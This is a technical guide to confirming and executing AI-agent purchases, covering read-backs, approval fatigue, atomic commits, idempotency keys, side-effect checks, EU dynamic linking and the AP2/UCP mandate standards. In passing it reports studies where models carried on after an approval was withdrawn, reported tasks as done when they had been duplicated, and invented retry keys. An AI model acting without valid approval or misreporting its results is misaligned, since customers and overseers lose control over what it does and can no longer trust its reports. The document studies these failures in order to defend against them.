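A caller can't look back at a spoken total, so a spoken read-back has to be short. Evidence from aviation suggests a limit of about four items. Cardosi (1994), in *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, cites her earlier study of messages to aircraft between airports. Misunderstandings and requests to repeat affected 1% to 3% of clearances with up to four items of information, but 8% of those with five or more. "Two widgets, to your home address, for fifty-four dollars" has four items. For an order with 12 different products, the shop should send a link to a panel instead.

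Some numbers and names sound alike. The speech template can give an amount twice, as "fifty dollars, five zero", to distinguish it from fifteen. In medicine, Patient Safety Solutions' *Reminder on Telephone or Verbal Orders* (2020) relays advice from ISMP Canada, a medication-safety organisation, to say and then spell the patient's name, add a second identifier such as a birth date, and allow time for the read-back. A payment service could likewise say and spell the payee's name, as "Berg, B-E-R-G", and add the payee's bank, which would help a caller notice if the model had chosen Bergman instead.

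A spoken reply raises the same problem as a typed "yes", and speech recognition can add errors. On an ordinary phone, the system can instead say "Press 1 to order or 2 to cancel", and code can identify the tone that each key sends. The server should ignore any key pressed before the read-back finishes, or the caller could accept a total they haven't heard.

A smart speaker has no keypad, so the best option is usually a button in the customer's phone app. If there is no app, the system can ask the customer to say "order two for fifty-four dollars", and code can compare the recognised words with the staged order. This is closer to the original aviation practice, because the customer repeats the values. But speech recognition can get words wrong, so the shop should keep this method for small orders that the customer can return.

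### How often people notice

A customer checking a read-back is in the same position as an air traffic controller, and studies have measured how often trained controllers miss errors. Cardosi's team analysed 48 hours of recordings from ten US control towers, containing 8,444 substantive messages. Pilots made 19 errors in reading messages back, and controllers missed seven of them, or 37%. With so few errors, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 20% and 60%. Cardosi also cites a study in which controllers handling aircraft near airports corrected only half of the wrong read-backs.

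Hospitals took up the practice for a similar reason. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004) describe misunderstood laboratory results as an avoidable risk and aviation as the model for reducing it. The US hospital goal described in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory also requires the caller to confirm the read-back. However, hospital counts of corrected errors omit those that neither person notices, which can be found later only if someone records the call. The 92 surgical staff surveyed in *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery* generally agreed that read-backs reduce errors, but saw lack of time as a significant barrier.

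Bank customers have a task closer to the shop's. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) studied banks that send transaction details to the customer for approval through a separate channel. Participants using a simulated bank received a text message with an authorisation code and an account number, which sometimes differed from the intended one. According to Finextra's *SMS banking passwords fail to stop hackers*, 21% of the altered payments went through when at least five digits were wrong, and 61% when only one was. Code that verifies check digits catches any single wrong digit, which these customers missed more often than larger changes.

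People may also compare the wrong things. Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, asked 100 online-banking customers to pay two invoices using the approval method they used with their own bank. For the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the payee's account number and displayed the new one on the confirmation page. A majority didn't check at all, and many others compared the details with that page instead of the invoice. A shopper could make the same mistake by checking the panel against the assistant's last message. In Carvalho and colleagues' study, 71% accepted a message with a false claim about checkout. Quoting the shopper's own request in the panel gives them something better to compare with.

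In Yan's study, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, including small purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action still accepted 96 of the 238 unrequested ones, or 40.3%. Twelve of them approved 12 dollars of travel insurance, and 11 approved a 25-dollar lounge pass. They spent about eight seconds on each prompt. Some may have noticed that a purchase was unrequested and wanted it anyway, so the 40.3% may not be purely a failure of attention. The shop can't tell deliberate approvals from inattentive ones, because both produce the same valid record.

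People who wrote standing rules did no better. They approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that their rules sent back to them for a decision. Yan warns that the comparison is rough because this group saw a different selection of prompts.

Confidence also doesn't show that someone has checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. In one of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of the agent's work made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

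*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models as automated approvers. A card rendered by trusted code raised the catch rate from 0.30 to 0.98, but the models refused 16% of harmless near misses.

### What happens when prompts become routine

People who see the same prompt repeatedly tend to stop reading it. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users of AI agents said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always allow" just to stop the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Prompts that showed a command but not its effect contributed to 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval.

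*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue, so the shop shouldn't treat 20 approvals in a row as permission to stop asking. Making the panel look different from a cookie notice may help, since Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when they resembled familiar boilerplate.

Confirmation stops fewer wrong orders as customers become less attentive. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 orders and 50 are still wrong after field validation. If customers notice 60% of the wrong orders, they stop 30 and 20 go through. If the prompts become routine and customers notice only 30%, 35 go through. At 10%, the confirmation step stops only 5 and 45 go through, though every order still has a valid confirmation record.

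Asking less often can help if the shop picks the right orders. Suppose it asks about only 2,000 of the 10,000, such as those with a new address or an unusual quantity, and customers still notice 60% of the wrong orders they see. If the 2,000 include 40 of the 50 wrong orders, customers stop 24 and 26 go through, fewer than the 35 that go through when inattentive customers see every order. But if the 2,000 include only 20 of the wrong orders, customers stop 12 and 38 go through. At these notice rates, asking selectively stops more wrong orders than asking every time only if the selection includes more than half of them.

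Customers also cancel correct orders by mistake. If they cancel 1% of the 9,950 correct orders, the shop loses or delays about 100 good orders, which is more than the number of bad ones. A "Change" button prevents some of these cancellations, because a customer who doubts one value can change it without cancelling the order.

Better field validation helps however carefully customers check their orders. If stricter checks cut the number of wrong orders from 50 to 10, and customers notice just 30% of those 10, only seven go through.

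## Executing the confirmed transaction once and checking the result

Once the customer has pressed the button, the database holds a confirmation record for order 7731. The server must carry out exactly that order, charge for it only once, and find out what actually happened.

### The commit procedure

To commit a change is to make it permanent. The server's code commits the widget order in eight steps:

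1. Load the staged order by its number. The execution function accepts the order number and nothing else, so the model can't slip in a new quantity, address or total.
2. Open a database transaction, a group of changes that the database makes either all together or not at all. Lock the order, the confirmation record, and the catalogue, address and reservation entries behind the order, so that no other program can change them until the database transaction ends.
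3. Rebuild the canonical text from the current records, using the saved nonce and expiry time, and compute the state hash again.
4. Compare the new hash with the one in the confirmation record, and stop if they differ.
5. Check that the confirmation record is unused and still valid, then mark it as used.
6. Save the order as accepted, turn the stock reservation into a sale, and write the card payment to an outbox, a table of messages waiting to go out. Then end the database transaction, which makes steps 5 and 6 permanent together.
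7. Have a separate program pick up the payment from the outbox and send it to the payment company.
8. Read the order and the payment from the systems of record, and compare them with the confirmed values.

If the server crashes before step 6 ends, the database undoes everything and the confirmation remains unused. If it crashes later, the payment is still in the outbox and the program can send it after a restart.

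*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a similar system. It treats everything a model writes as a proposal, which ordinary code checks against the current state and then accepts or rejects. The system sends outside actions through an outbox after the database has recorded them. In a small trial, the code accepted 24 of the 40 changes that language models proposed to plans already under way. The checks reduced transactions per second by 5.2% to 6.6%, and they catch only hazards that someone has written a rule for.

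### Why comparison and execution must be one step

Suppose the server compared the hashes without locking anything and placed the order a moment later. If the customer pressed "Cancel" in between, the order would still go through. If the customer pressed the order button twice, two requests would arrive a few milliseconds apart. The server would find the confirmation unused both times and order four widgets instead of two.

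A single conditional update, like the one that reserves stock, prevents the double order:

```
UPDATE confirmations SET used = TRUE
WHERE order_id = 'ORD-7731' AND used = FALSE AND expires > now()
```

The database reports how many rows it changed. The first request changes one row and continues. The second waits for the first to finish, changes no rows and stops.

Security engineers call the gap between checking something and acting on it "time of check to time of use". Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this gap in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks for AI agents. In 56 of the 66 tasks with more than one tool call, an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it not having changed. That figure counts tasks in which a change could do harm, but doesn't measure how often one would.

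Automatic detection worked poorly. GPT-4o labelled risky pairs of tools from their descriptions, and a monitor built on those labels found 25% of the vulnerable tasks when it checked the benchmark's own tool calls and 14% when it checked the agent's. Combining two tools into one worked better and cut the average gap in the messaging tasks from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

If a price changes at random about every two hours, a 0.07-second gap would affect about one order in 100,000. But a double press sends two requests close together, and both can easily fall within that gap. Only a lock or a conditional update closes it completely.

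*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that two common agent tools, LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands development kit, run an approved call without rereading the approval or the state behind it. The paper also collected 17 security advisories from three agent products. In five, the approval stayed in force after what it covered had changed. For example, someone approved running a script and the product ran a rewritten version. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered.

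Models don't reliably check that an approval still holds before they act. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which the owner withdrew an approval, or changed a fact it depended on, after the agent had started. The instructions stated that the agent could act only while the approval still held. Without any notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without valid approval in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Sonnet in none. When the models instead had a tool for checking the approval's status, GPT-5.6 Sol still acted without valid approval in two runs and Sonnet in 22, because Sonnet often didn't use the tool. A service that checked the approval in the same step as the write blocked all such actions.

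A lock works only on the shop's own database. For cases where a supplier's system controls the price and stock, Santos-Grueiro proposes a single-use reservation that expires. For example, the supplier would promise two widgets at 25.00 until 15:10, and the shop would use up that promise in the same step that saves the order. The drawback is that the supplier can't withdraw the promise early.

The lock doesn't cover the payment company's system either. *Matoi* (2026) describes the same limit with GitHub, the code-hosting service, where a check just before sending a request isn't atomic with the change GitHub makes, and withdrawing the approval locally can't recall a request already sent. Once the outbox program has sent the payment, the shop should replace "Cancel" with a request for a refund.

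### When the price changes before the customer answers

A stale confirmation is one that the customer gives for a state that has changed before execution. In this example, staff raise the widget's price while the customer is reading the panel:

| Time | Event | Widget price |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00:00 | The panel shows 54.00, and the server stores the state hash | 25.00 (version 8) |
| 15:00:25 | Staff raise the price in the catalogue | 27.00 (version 9) |
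| 15:00:40 | The customer presses "Order 2 widgets for 54.00 USD" | 27.00 (version 9) |
| 15:00:41 | The server rebuilds the hash, finds a difference and stops | 27.00 (version 9) |
| 15:00:42 | A new panel shows "Total: 58.32 USD (was 54.00)" | 27.00 (version 9) |

The button press is valid because it carries the hash that the server stored with the panel. The server detects the price change only when it rebuilds the hash in step 3 of the commit procedure. Without that check, the server might sell the widgets at the old price or, if it recalculated the total, charge 58.32 to a customer who had agreed to 54.00.

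After a mismatch, the server should stage the order again from current records instead of retrying the old version. The design in *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (2026) has a similar check for changes to shared data and also discards a stale candidate.

The server wouldn't have to ask again after a price rise if the shop promised to honour the displayed price until the confirmation expires. The shop would save the offer as a separate record, "W-117 at 25.00 until 15:10", and hash that record's version in place of the catalogue price and its version. A price rise would then leave the hash unchanged. The catalogue's description of W-117 would need its own version number, so that a change to the product still voided the confirmation.

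Honouring the old price costs the shop 4.32 on this order. If the same rise affected 55 of every 10,000 orders, the shop would lose about 238 per 10,000 orders. If it asked again instead and one in five of those 55 customers gave up at the second panel, it would lose 11 orders worth 594, though the lost profit would be less than that. For small price changes, honouring the displayed price seems the better choice, except for obvious errors such as a widget listed at 2.50.

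A price cut is simpler because few customers would object to paying less than they accepted. At 23.00 per widget, the total with tax is 49.68. The shop can code an exception for lower prices that applies only if every other field still matches.

A change to the product, quantity, payee, address or card always requires a new confirmation, because the shop can't know which version the customer would accept. The easiest way to handle stock is to reserve it for at least as long as the confirmation is valid, so that the widgets are still available when the customer says yes.

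### How often confirmations go stale

If changes to a field come at random times, the chance of at least one change while the customer decides is:

```
stale share = 1 - e^(-n × t / T)
```

Here *t* is the time the customer takes, *T* is the average time between changes to one field, and *n* is the number of fields that change independently. If one field changes every two hours (7,200 seconds) on average and the customer takes 40 seconds, *t*/*T* is 0.0056 and the share is about 0.55%. With ten such fields, the share is about 5.4%.

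| Time to answer | One field | Ten fields |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 0.55% | 5.4% |
| 5 minutes | 4.1% | 34% |

A customer who stops to find a bank card can easily take five minutes, and a third of such customers would have to confirm again if the hash covered ten fields like these. This is another reason to exclude harmless fields that change often, such as a delivery estimate, from the hash.

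Real changes are rarely spread evenly over time. A shop that loads new prices at three in the morning will see almost no stale confirmations, while one that loads them at noon will void many open confirmation panels at once. The shop can count its mismatches by field. If most come from a single field, that field may need a reservation or a less sensitive version number.

### When the response gets lost

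The outbox program sends the 54.00 payment and waits, but no answer comes. The request may have got lost, or the payment company may have charged the card and its answer got lost. The shop can't tell which happened, so sending the payment again may charge the customer twice, and giving up may cancel an order that the customer has paid for.

An idempotency key solves this when the payment company supports one. The shop creates a key, such as PAY-7731, and saves it with the payment in the outbox before the first attempt. The payment company charges the card and stores the result under that key. If the same request arrives again, the company returns the stored result without charging the card again. Services that follow Stripe's rules also reject a known key that arrives with different details, such as an amount of 58.32 instead of 54.00.

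*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents cope with lost responses. Nine models worked with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and the experiments totalled 25,930 runs. The test software made some requests time out or fail, and a ledger recorded what had actually taken effect.

When an action had succeeded but the response was lost, six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, almost always checked the result before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still in transit, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then the first one went through. When the network delivered a single request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs. No error appeared in those runs, so only a key on the original request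 could have helped.

Li proves that checking can't solve the problem of delayed requests in general. If a payment is either lost for good or waiting in a queue, every check finds no payment in both cases until the queued one goes through. Any program that eventually pays again in the first case will therefore do so at the same moment in the second, and if the queue is slow enough, the customer pays twice.

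Waiting longer helps only if the payment company guarantees a maximum delay. With delays of up to two hours, a program that waited until an hour after the original request got 84% of runs exactly right, taking an average of 50 simulated minutes per run. Software that attached keys reached 94% in 1.5 minutes. Agents resent a delayed request with its original key in 432 cases, and none produced a duplicate. The remaining errors came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or made up a new one for the retry, such as by adding "-retry1".

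The model should therefore not choose the key. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) found in *RetryBench* that the wording of a label can change a model's choice. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key for a retry and an invalid one. When the prompt labelled the invalid key "Candidate recovery key", the model retried with the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions, compared with 39 of 40 when the label was "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time, but code that reads the key from the outbox works the same whichever model the shop uses.

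*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes the key from the agent, the action, its contents and a block of time. A program that crashed and recomputed the key in the next block would get a different key and could charge the customer twice. A customer who meant to place the same order twice within one block would get only one order. A key tied to a single confirmation record avoids both errors.

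### Reading the state before a retry

A key prevents a duplicate payment only until the payment company deletes it. In their tests, Liu and colleagues assume this happens after 24 hours. If the outbox program breaks down on Friday and restarts on Monday, the old key may no longer work. Some services don't accept keys at all. In either case, the program has to look up the payment before it tries again.

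If it finds a payment of 54.00 for order 7731, it records the result and doesn't retry. "Not found" is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues list three situations that can produce this answer, and the number of charges in the end depends on what the program does next:

| Action after "not found" | Payment failed | Payment still in progress | Payment made but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same valid key | One charge | One charge | One charge |
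| Retry with a new key | One charge | Two charges | Two charges |
| Wait | No charge | One charge | One charge |

Without a valid key, a retry is safe only if the payment company confirms that the first attempt has ended without a charge and can't go through later. If the company can't confirm this, a staff member should contact it.

A poor lookup can lead to more duplicates than no lookup at all. In Li's tests, the leading models duplicated 28% to 31% of ordinary writes that they could look up but only 13% of those they couldn't, because without a lookup they usually asked a person. Automatic retries hidden in standard software did the most damage, cutting the share of runs with exactly one result from 72% to 50%, because they repeated the action before the model had seen any error. A shop should switch off such retries for payments or make sure that each one carries the original key.

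Lookup code should be able to return "unknown" as well as "yes" and "no". In the design by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, the program waits and looks again after an "unknown", and repeats the action with the same key only after a "no". The lookup must also compare the contents, because a server that fails halfway may leave an invoice entry without its amount. Their check therefore requires both the right invoice number and the right amount.

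### Checking everything that the transaction changed

Even when the lookup finds a single correct payment, something else may have changed too. Databases can contain triggers, which are small programs that run automatically when a record changes. For example, a forgotten trigger might enrol the customer in a paid delivery plan after every second order, but order 7731 would still show two widgets at 54.00.

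EffectMatch, the system described in *Beyond Approved Actions*, checks for such side effects. For invoice 4711, the accounting example mentioned earlier, an agent is to change the status from "pending" to "paid". Before anything runs, the application, not the agent, lists the changes it approves:

```
invoice 4711: status pending -> paid
(no other change)
```

EffectMatch ties this approval to the current state of the task and allows it only one use. It marks the approval as used before the first change, so a crash can't make it valid again. Then it runs the agent's command inside a database transaction that it holds open, while its own triggers record every write to a registered set of tables.

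In the example, a trigger in the application also inserts a notification that nobody approved. The command reports success. Reading only the invoice row would show "paid", as expected, and miss the notification. EffectMatch compares the full list of writes with the approved list, finds the extra write and undoes both writes, which leaves the invoice pending. It also saves this decision so that a program that starts later doesn't treat the invoice as paid.

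The comparison has three possible outcomes:

- Exact: EffectMatch has a complete list of the changes, and it matches the approved list.
- Diverged: the list is complete but doesn't match.
- Indeterminate: EffectMatch can't establish that the list is complete, for instance because a response from another company got lost.

Only an exact outcome lets the next task start.

The strictest test used 12 tasks from shopping, customer support and travel. The researchers worked out the correct result of each in advance from the customer's request, then introduced four kinds of fault: a missing write, a repeated write, a wrong value and a change to an unrelated field. In one task, a customer cancelled an unshipped phone case and was due a refund of 35. When the researchers changed the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected it. The fault changed the result in 39 of the 48 task-fault combinations. EffectMatch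 rejected all 39 in each of three repetitions, while a simpler system that cancelled the work only when a tool reported an error accepted them all. The other nine combinations were repeated writes that left the result unchanged.

A broader test covered 206 public tasks, with three runs of each version:

| Version | Direct execution | Cancel on tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault: correct results out of 618 | 618 | 597 | 618 |
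| Missing write: wrong results saved | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Repeated write: wrong results saved | 138 | 138 | 0 |

The reference was the saved result of an earlier clean run, so the test shows that EffectMatch can enforce a correct answer once it has one, but not where a shop would get that answer. The researchers planted all the faults themselves. Each repetition replayed the same calls, so the three runs aren't independent evidence.

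When real agents did the work, EffectMatch saved the correct result in 51 of 54 runs. The other three succeeded on a rerun after the researchers fixed a fault in how the software finished a task.

A further experiment shows why a reviewer can't replace this check. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 38 requests, each of which had a harmless version and a version with a hidden side effect. The two versions looked identical before execution. It approved eight requests, which would have let their hidden side effects through, and held back the other 30, which would have blocked their harmless versions.

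The checks add too little time for a customer to notice. Across 18 tasks, EffectMatch added a median of 1.08 milliseconds. Execution took 4.35 times as long, but only because the tasks took less than a millisecond without it. Also checking the database's own configuration for unmonitored ways to write or send data raised the median for one operation from 13.29 to 29.13 milliseconds. These times exclude the model and any remote service.

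Other drawbacks could matter more. EffectMatch locks all registered tables until it finishes, and the timings for single operations don't show how long other orders would wait in a busy shop. Someone has to write the rules that produce the approved list for each kind of transaction. The PostgreSQL version works only with a restricted database setup and won't run if it finds a route it can't monitor.

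A badly timed crash also leaves work for staff. In 90 runs, the program stopped after saving a correct result but before recording its decision. In all 90, EffectMatch held back the next task until someone could sort out the record.

EffectMatch is most limited with other companies' systems, where it usually can't hold a change open and inspect it. After a card payment, it could only check what the payment company reports and stop the next step if something was wrong, but it couldn't reverse the charge.

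The widget shop can apply the same idea on a smaller scale. For order 7731, the approved list would contain one new order for two widgets, one charge of 54.00, two fewer widgets in stock and one confirmation email. Code can check the first three against the shop's database and the payment company's records, and search for any other new entry under the customer's number.

The system should then use a template to report the result, because models often fail to detect errors. In 90% of Li's runs that ended with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

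| Result of the check | Message to the customer |
|---|---|
| Everything matches | "Order 7731 is placed. We charged 54.00 USD." |
| No order and no charge | "We didn't place order 7731 or charge your card." |
| Unknown | "We don't know yet whether your payment went through. Please don't order again. We'll write to you by 16:00." |
| Something differs | "There is a problem with order 7731. Our staff are looking into it." |

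If staff find a second charge of 54.00, refunding it is a new transaction, with its own staged record, state hash and idempotency key. The refund shouldn't run under the customer's confirmation, which covered only the purchase. A staff member can approve the refund instead.

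## Confirmation and hashes in payment rules and agent payment standards

Since September 2019, European Union law has required banks to tie a customer's approval of an online payment to its amount and payee. Newer standards for purchases by AI agents tie the approval to the whole order, or to limits the customer sets in advance.

### Dynamic linking in European law

The European rule, called dynamic linking, is in Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). It applies when a bank or other payment provider uses strong customer authentication, which combines at least two kinds of evidence: something the payer knows (such as a PIN), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). A successful check produces an authentication code, which can be a number that the payer types or a signature that a banking app makes in the background. For a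 remote payment, Article 5 requires that:

- the provider makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee;
- the code is specific to that amount and payee;
- the code that the provider accepts matches the amount and payee the payer agreed to;
- any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

If the widget shop sold in euros, the customer's banking app might show "Widget Shop, 54.00 EUR" before asking for a fingerprint. Changing the amount to 81.00 EUR after that would void the authentication code. The provider may accept each code only once, as with the shop's confirmation record. It must also protect the authenticity of the displayed details at every stage, which would be hard if a model wrote them.

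Dynamic linking protects fewer fields than the shop's state hash. Its code, like the hash in Matuszak's payment agent, doesn't cover the goods or the delivery address. For a batch of payments, the code covers only the total and the payees. Suppose a business approves payments of 54.00 to one supplier and 81.00 to another, and its assistant then swaps the amounts. The total is still 135.00 and the payees are the same, so Article 5 doesn't require the code to fail. A hash that included each payee's amount would detect the swap.

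Providers may also skip strong authentication for a remote payment of up to 30 euros, if earlier payments since the last check total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five. They can do the same for payments to a payee on the customer's trusted list, later payments in a series with the same amount and payee, and payments that their own analysis rates as low-risk. An order for one widget at 27.00 euros with tax could therefore go through without any code, so the shop can't rely on the bank to ask the customer.

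The European Union is replacing the law behind the rule. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the compromise text of the new Payment Services Regulation, keeps dynamic linking for remote payment orders. It also requires dynamic linking, or measures with the same effect, when a customer pays by holding a phone near a shop's terminal and the authentication needs the phone's internet connection. The European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, must draft new technical standards within a year after the regulation enters into force. Those standards will set the detailed requirements and exemptions, so the current ones could change.

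The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The European Parliament's plenary vote is provisionally set for 14 December, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). If the regulation appears in the EU's official journal between mid-January and the end of March 2027, most of it will start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029. The 2018 rule remains in force in the meantime.

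### A purchase with the customer present

AP2, which Google released in September 2025, and the mandates extension of UCP together cover the rest of the order. A mandate is a signed statement of what the customer authorised, and a closed mandate covers one exact purchase. AP2 uses two closed mandates, a checkout mandate that shows the shop what the customer agreed to buy and a payment mandate that shows the payment companies what they may charge.

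Under AP2 v0.2 and the UCP version of 25 August 2026, the widget order would go through these steps:

1. The shop signs the checkout. The agent asks for two widgets, and the shop returns a checkout with a total of 5400 cents. The shop's code leaves out the field called `ap2`, puts the rest in canonical form, adds a header that names the algorithm and the key, and signs the result. With the algorithm ES256, signing starts by hashing this text with SHA-256. The signature covers the header too, so nobody can substitute another algorithm unnoticed.
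2. The platform, meaning the company that runs the shopping assistant, rebuilds the same text and checks the signature with the shop's published key. If the agent has changed 5400 to 4500, the check fails. The platform must do this before it shows the checkout to the customer.
3. A trusted surface shows the order. This is a screen or app that AP2 requires to be non-agentic: ordinary code handles all its communication, and no language model does any of its processing.
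4. The customer approves, and software signs both mandates. In AP2, a hash of the shop's signed checkout ties each mandate to that checkout. In UCP, the checkout mandate contains the full checkout with the shop's signature, so the new signature covers the old one.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the customer's card, checks the payment mandate and returns a payment credential.
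6. The shop receives the credential and the checkout mandate. It checks the mandate's signature and expiry, then its own signature on the checkout inside. Finally, it compares that checkout with the live session, meaning the order as it now stands on the shop's server.
7. The payment processor checks that the credential is for this checkout and takes the payment. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

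UCP defines an error code for most of the ways this can fail:

| Check | What the software hashes or compares | Error code |
|---|---|---|
| Platform checks the shop's signature | Header and canonical checkout, without `ap2` | `merchant_authorization_missing` or `merchant_authorization_invalid` |
| Shop looks for a mandate | Nothing | `mandate_required` |
| Shop looks up the platform's key | Nothing | `agent_missing_key` |
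| Shop checks the mandate | The signed mandate, including the checkout | `mandate_invalid_signature` or `mandate_expired` |
| Shop checks its own signature in the mandate | The same header and canonical checkout | `merchant_authorization_invalid` |
| Shop compares the mandate with the live session | Order number, totals and line items, without a hash | `mandate_scope_mismatch` |

The pairing in the last row is an inference. UCP describes `mandate_scope_mismatch` as the error for a mandate tied to a different checkout, and has no separate code for an order with the same number and a new total. AP2 does not specify the wording of errors. The shop reports a failure in its checkout receipt, and the credential provider reports one in a payment receipt.

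Once the shop and the platform have both declared support for the extension, neither may go back to an unprotected checkout, so an agent can't avoid these checks by leaving out the mandate.

The comparison with the live session catches a stale confirmation. Suppose the widget's price rises to 27.00 while the customer is reading. The mandate contains a total of 5400, and all its signatures are valid because the shop signed that total earlier. Under AP2's own rule, the shop compares the hash in the mandate with the checkout it sent for approval, and these still match. Under UCP, the shop also compares 5400 with the session's current total of 5832 and stops because the two differ.

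This works only if the session contains the new price. UCP compares the mandate with the session, not the catalogue, so if the session still holds the old price, the order goes through at 54.00. That is fine for a shop that chooses to honour displayed prices. Any other shop has to refresh the session just before the comparison, under the same lock as the order.

UCP lists only the order number, totals and line items as terms to compare. If the agent changes the delivery address after the customer has signed, and delivery costs the same, all three still match. The shop should also compare the address or, more simply, take every detail of the order from the signed mandate.

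The trusted surface should display the product, quantity and total from the signed checkout that the platform has just verified. In AP2, the agent assembles the contents of both mandates and passes them to the surface for display. The main specification lists verification duties for the shop, the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor, but not for the surface. If the surface displayed the agent's own description of the order, it would lose the benefit of the shop's signature.

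UCP allows two ways of signing at step 4. The platform can sign with a key on its own server after the customer consents, but the shop must then trust the platform's claim that the customer consented. Alternatively, the customer's digital wallet can sign with a private key that belongs to a credential from their bank. If the customer later denies approving the order, the wallet's signature is better evidence, for the same reason that a passkey's is.

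In a dispute, someone has to recompute the hashes and match each receipt to its mandate, so AP2 advises storing the mandates in their original encoded form. It doesn't specify how long to keep them.

A shop that runs its own confirmation panel may not need any of this. AP2 notes that when the customer is present, an ordinary online checkout can often replace the exchange of mandates, with the trusted surface communicating directly with the shop. Mandates are more useful when the assistant belongs to another company, or when a bank may later need proof of what the customer approved.

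### The dispute over signature algorithms

AP2 and UCP differ on which algorithms the shop may use to sign the checkout. The choice matters because a hash of guessable data can reveal its contents. The credential provider and the card network see a hash of the signed checkout in the payment mandate, but they don't need to know what the customer bought. If the shop's signed text for an order of two widgets were always the same, someone at the credential provider or card network could collect signed checkouts for common baskets, hash them and look for a match. AP2 calls this a rainbow table attack, after a type of precomputed table for reversing hashes.

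AP2's main specification requires an algorithm such as ECDSA, which normally uses a new random number for every signature. It rules out deterministic algorithms such as Ed25519, which always give the same signature for the same text and key. But UCP points out that AP2's security guidance allows any algorithm if the checkout contains enough entropy (unpredictable data). UCP counts each checkout's unique number as enough, even with Ed25519.

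The entropy rule seems better, as long as those numbers are random. Choosing ECDSA doesn't guarantee that, because a common variant derives its "random" number from the text and the key. Signing the same text twice with the same key then produces the same signature, as it does with Ed25519.

The January version of UCP (2026) had its own fixed list of three ECDSA algorithms and recommended ES256. The August version refers to AP2 for the binding rule and mentions an open AP2 proposal, number 268, to settle on entropy. Ed25519 appeals to developers because they could then use one key for both AP2 and Web Bot Auth, a method by which automated programs identify themselves to websites. One package listed on Socket, a site that checks open-source code, enforces the stricter rule and will not sign a checkout with Ed25519. ES256 with a random checkout number satisfies both rules.

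Both standards are young, and shops have to expect them to change. UCP identifies each version by date, and the shop and the platform state in their published profiles which version they support. Each AP2 mandate names its format with a version number, as in `mandate.checkout.open.1`, and software must accept only an exact match. An incompatible new format would get a new number, so an old program should reject it instead of misreading it.

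### Limits for a purchase while the customer is away

A customer who wants the agent to buy widgets overnight can't approve the final order. AP2 instead lets them sign open mandates, which set limits on the purchase. The customer approves these limits on a trusted surface. Each open mandate contains the agent's public key so that another agent can't use it. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish the task.

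When the agent finds a suitable checkout, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the customer's open mandates. The shop then uses ordinary code to check the limits on the order, and the credential provider does the same for the limits on the payment.

The package page on Socket lists ten types of limit in AP2 v0.2. Two apply to the order: the allowed shops and the line items. The other eight apply to the payment: the amount range, budget, payees, payment methods, payment initiation providers (companies that start bank transfers for customers), recurrence, date and reference.

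Suppose the customer signs limits for two of product W-117 from this shop, at no more than 60.00 in total, by Friday. Some wrong orders would fail and others would pass:

| What the agent orders | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three widgets | 81.00 | Rejected for the quantity and the amount |
| Two widget covers (W-171) | 38.88 | Rejected for the product |
| Two widgets from another shop | 54.00 | Rejected for the shop |
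| Two widgets after a price rise to 27.00 | 58.32 | Accepted |
| Two widgets with a 5.00 express delivery charge | 59.00 | Accepted |
| Two widgets sent to the old flat | 54.00 | Accepted |

The wrong address gets through because none of the ten types covers delivery. AP2 lets developers define new types by specifying a name, the fields and an evaluation method, so a shop could add an address limit. That limit would help only if both the customer's and the shop's software supported it.

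Looser limits let more errors through. If the customer had signed only "this shop, up to 60.00", the two covers would also pass. But tighter limits stop more orders the customer would have wanted. A cap of 54.00 blocks the purchase after any price rise, while a cap of 60.00 accepts widget prices up to 27.78.

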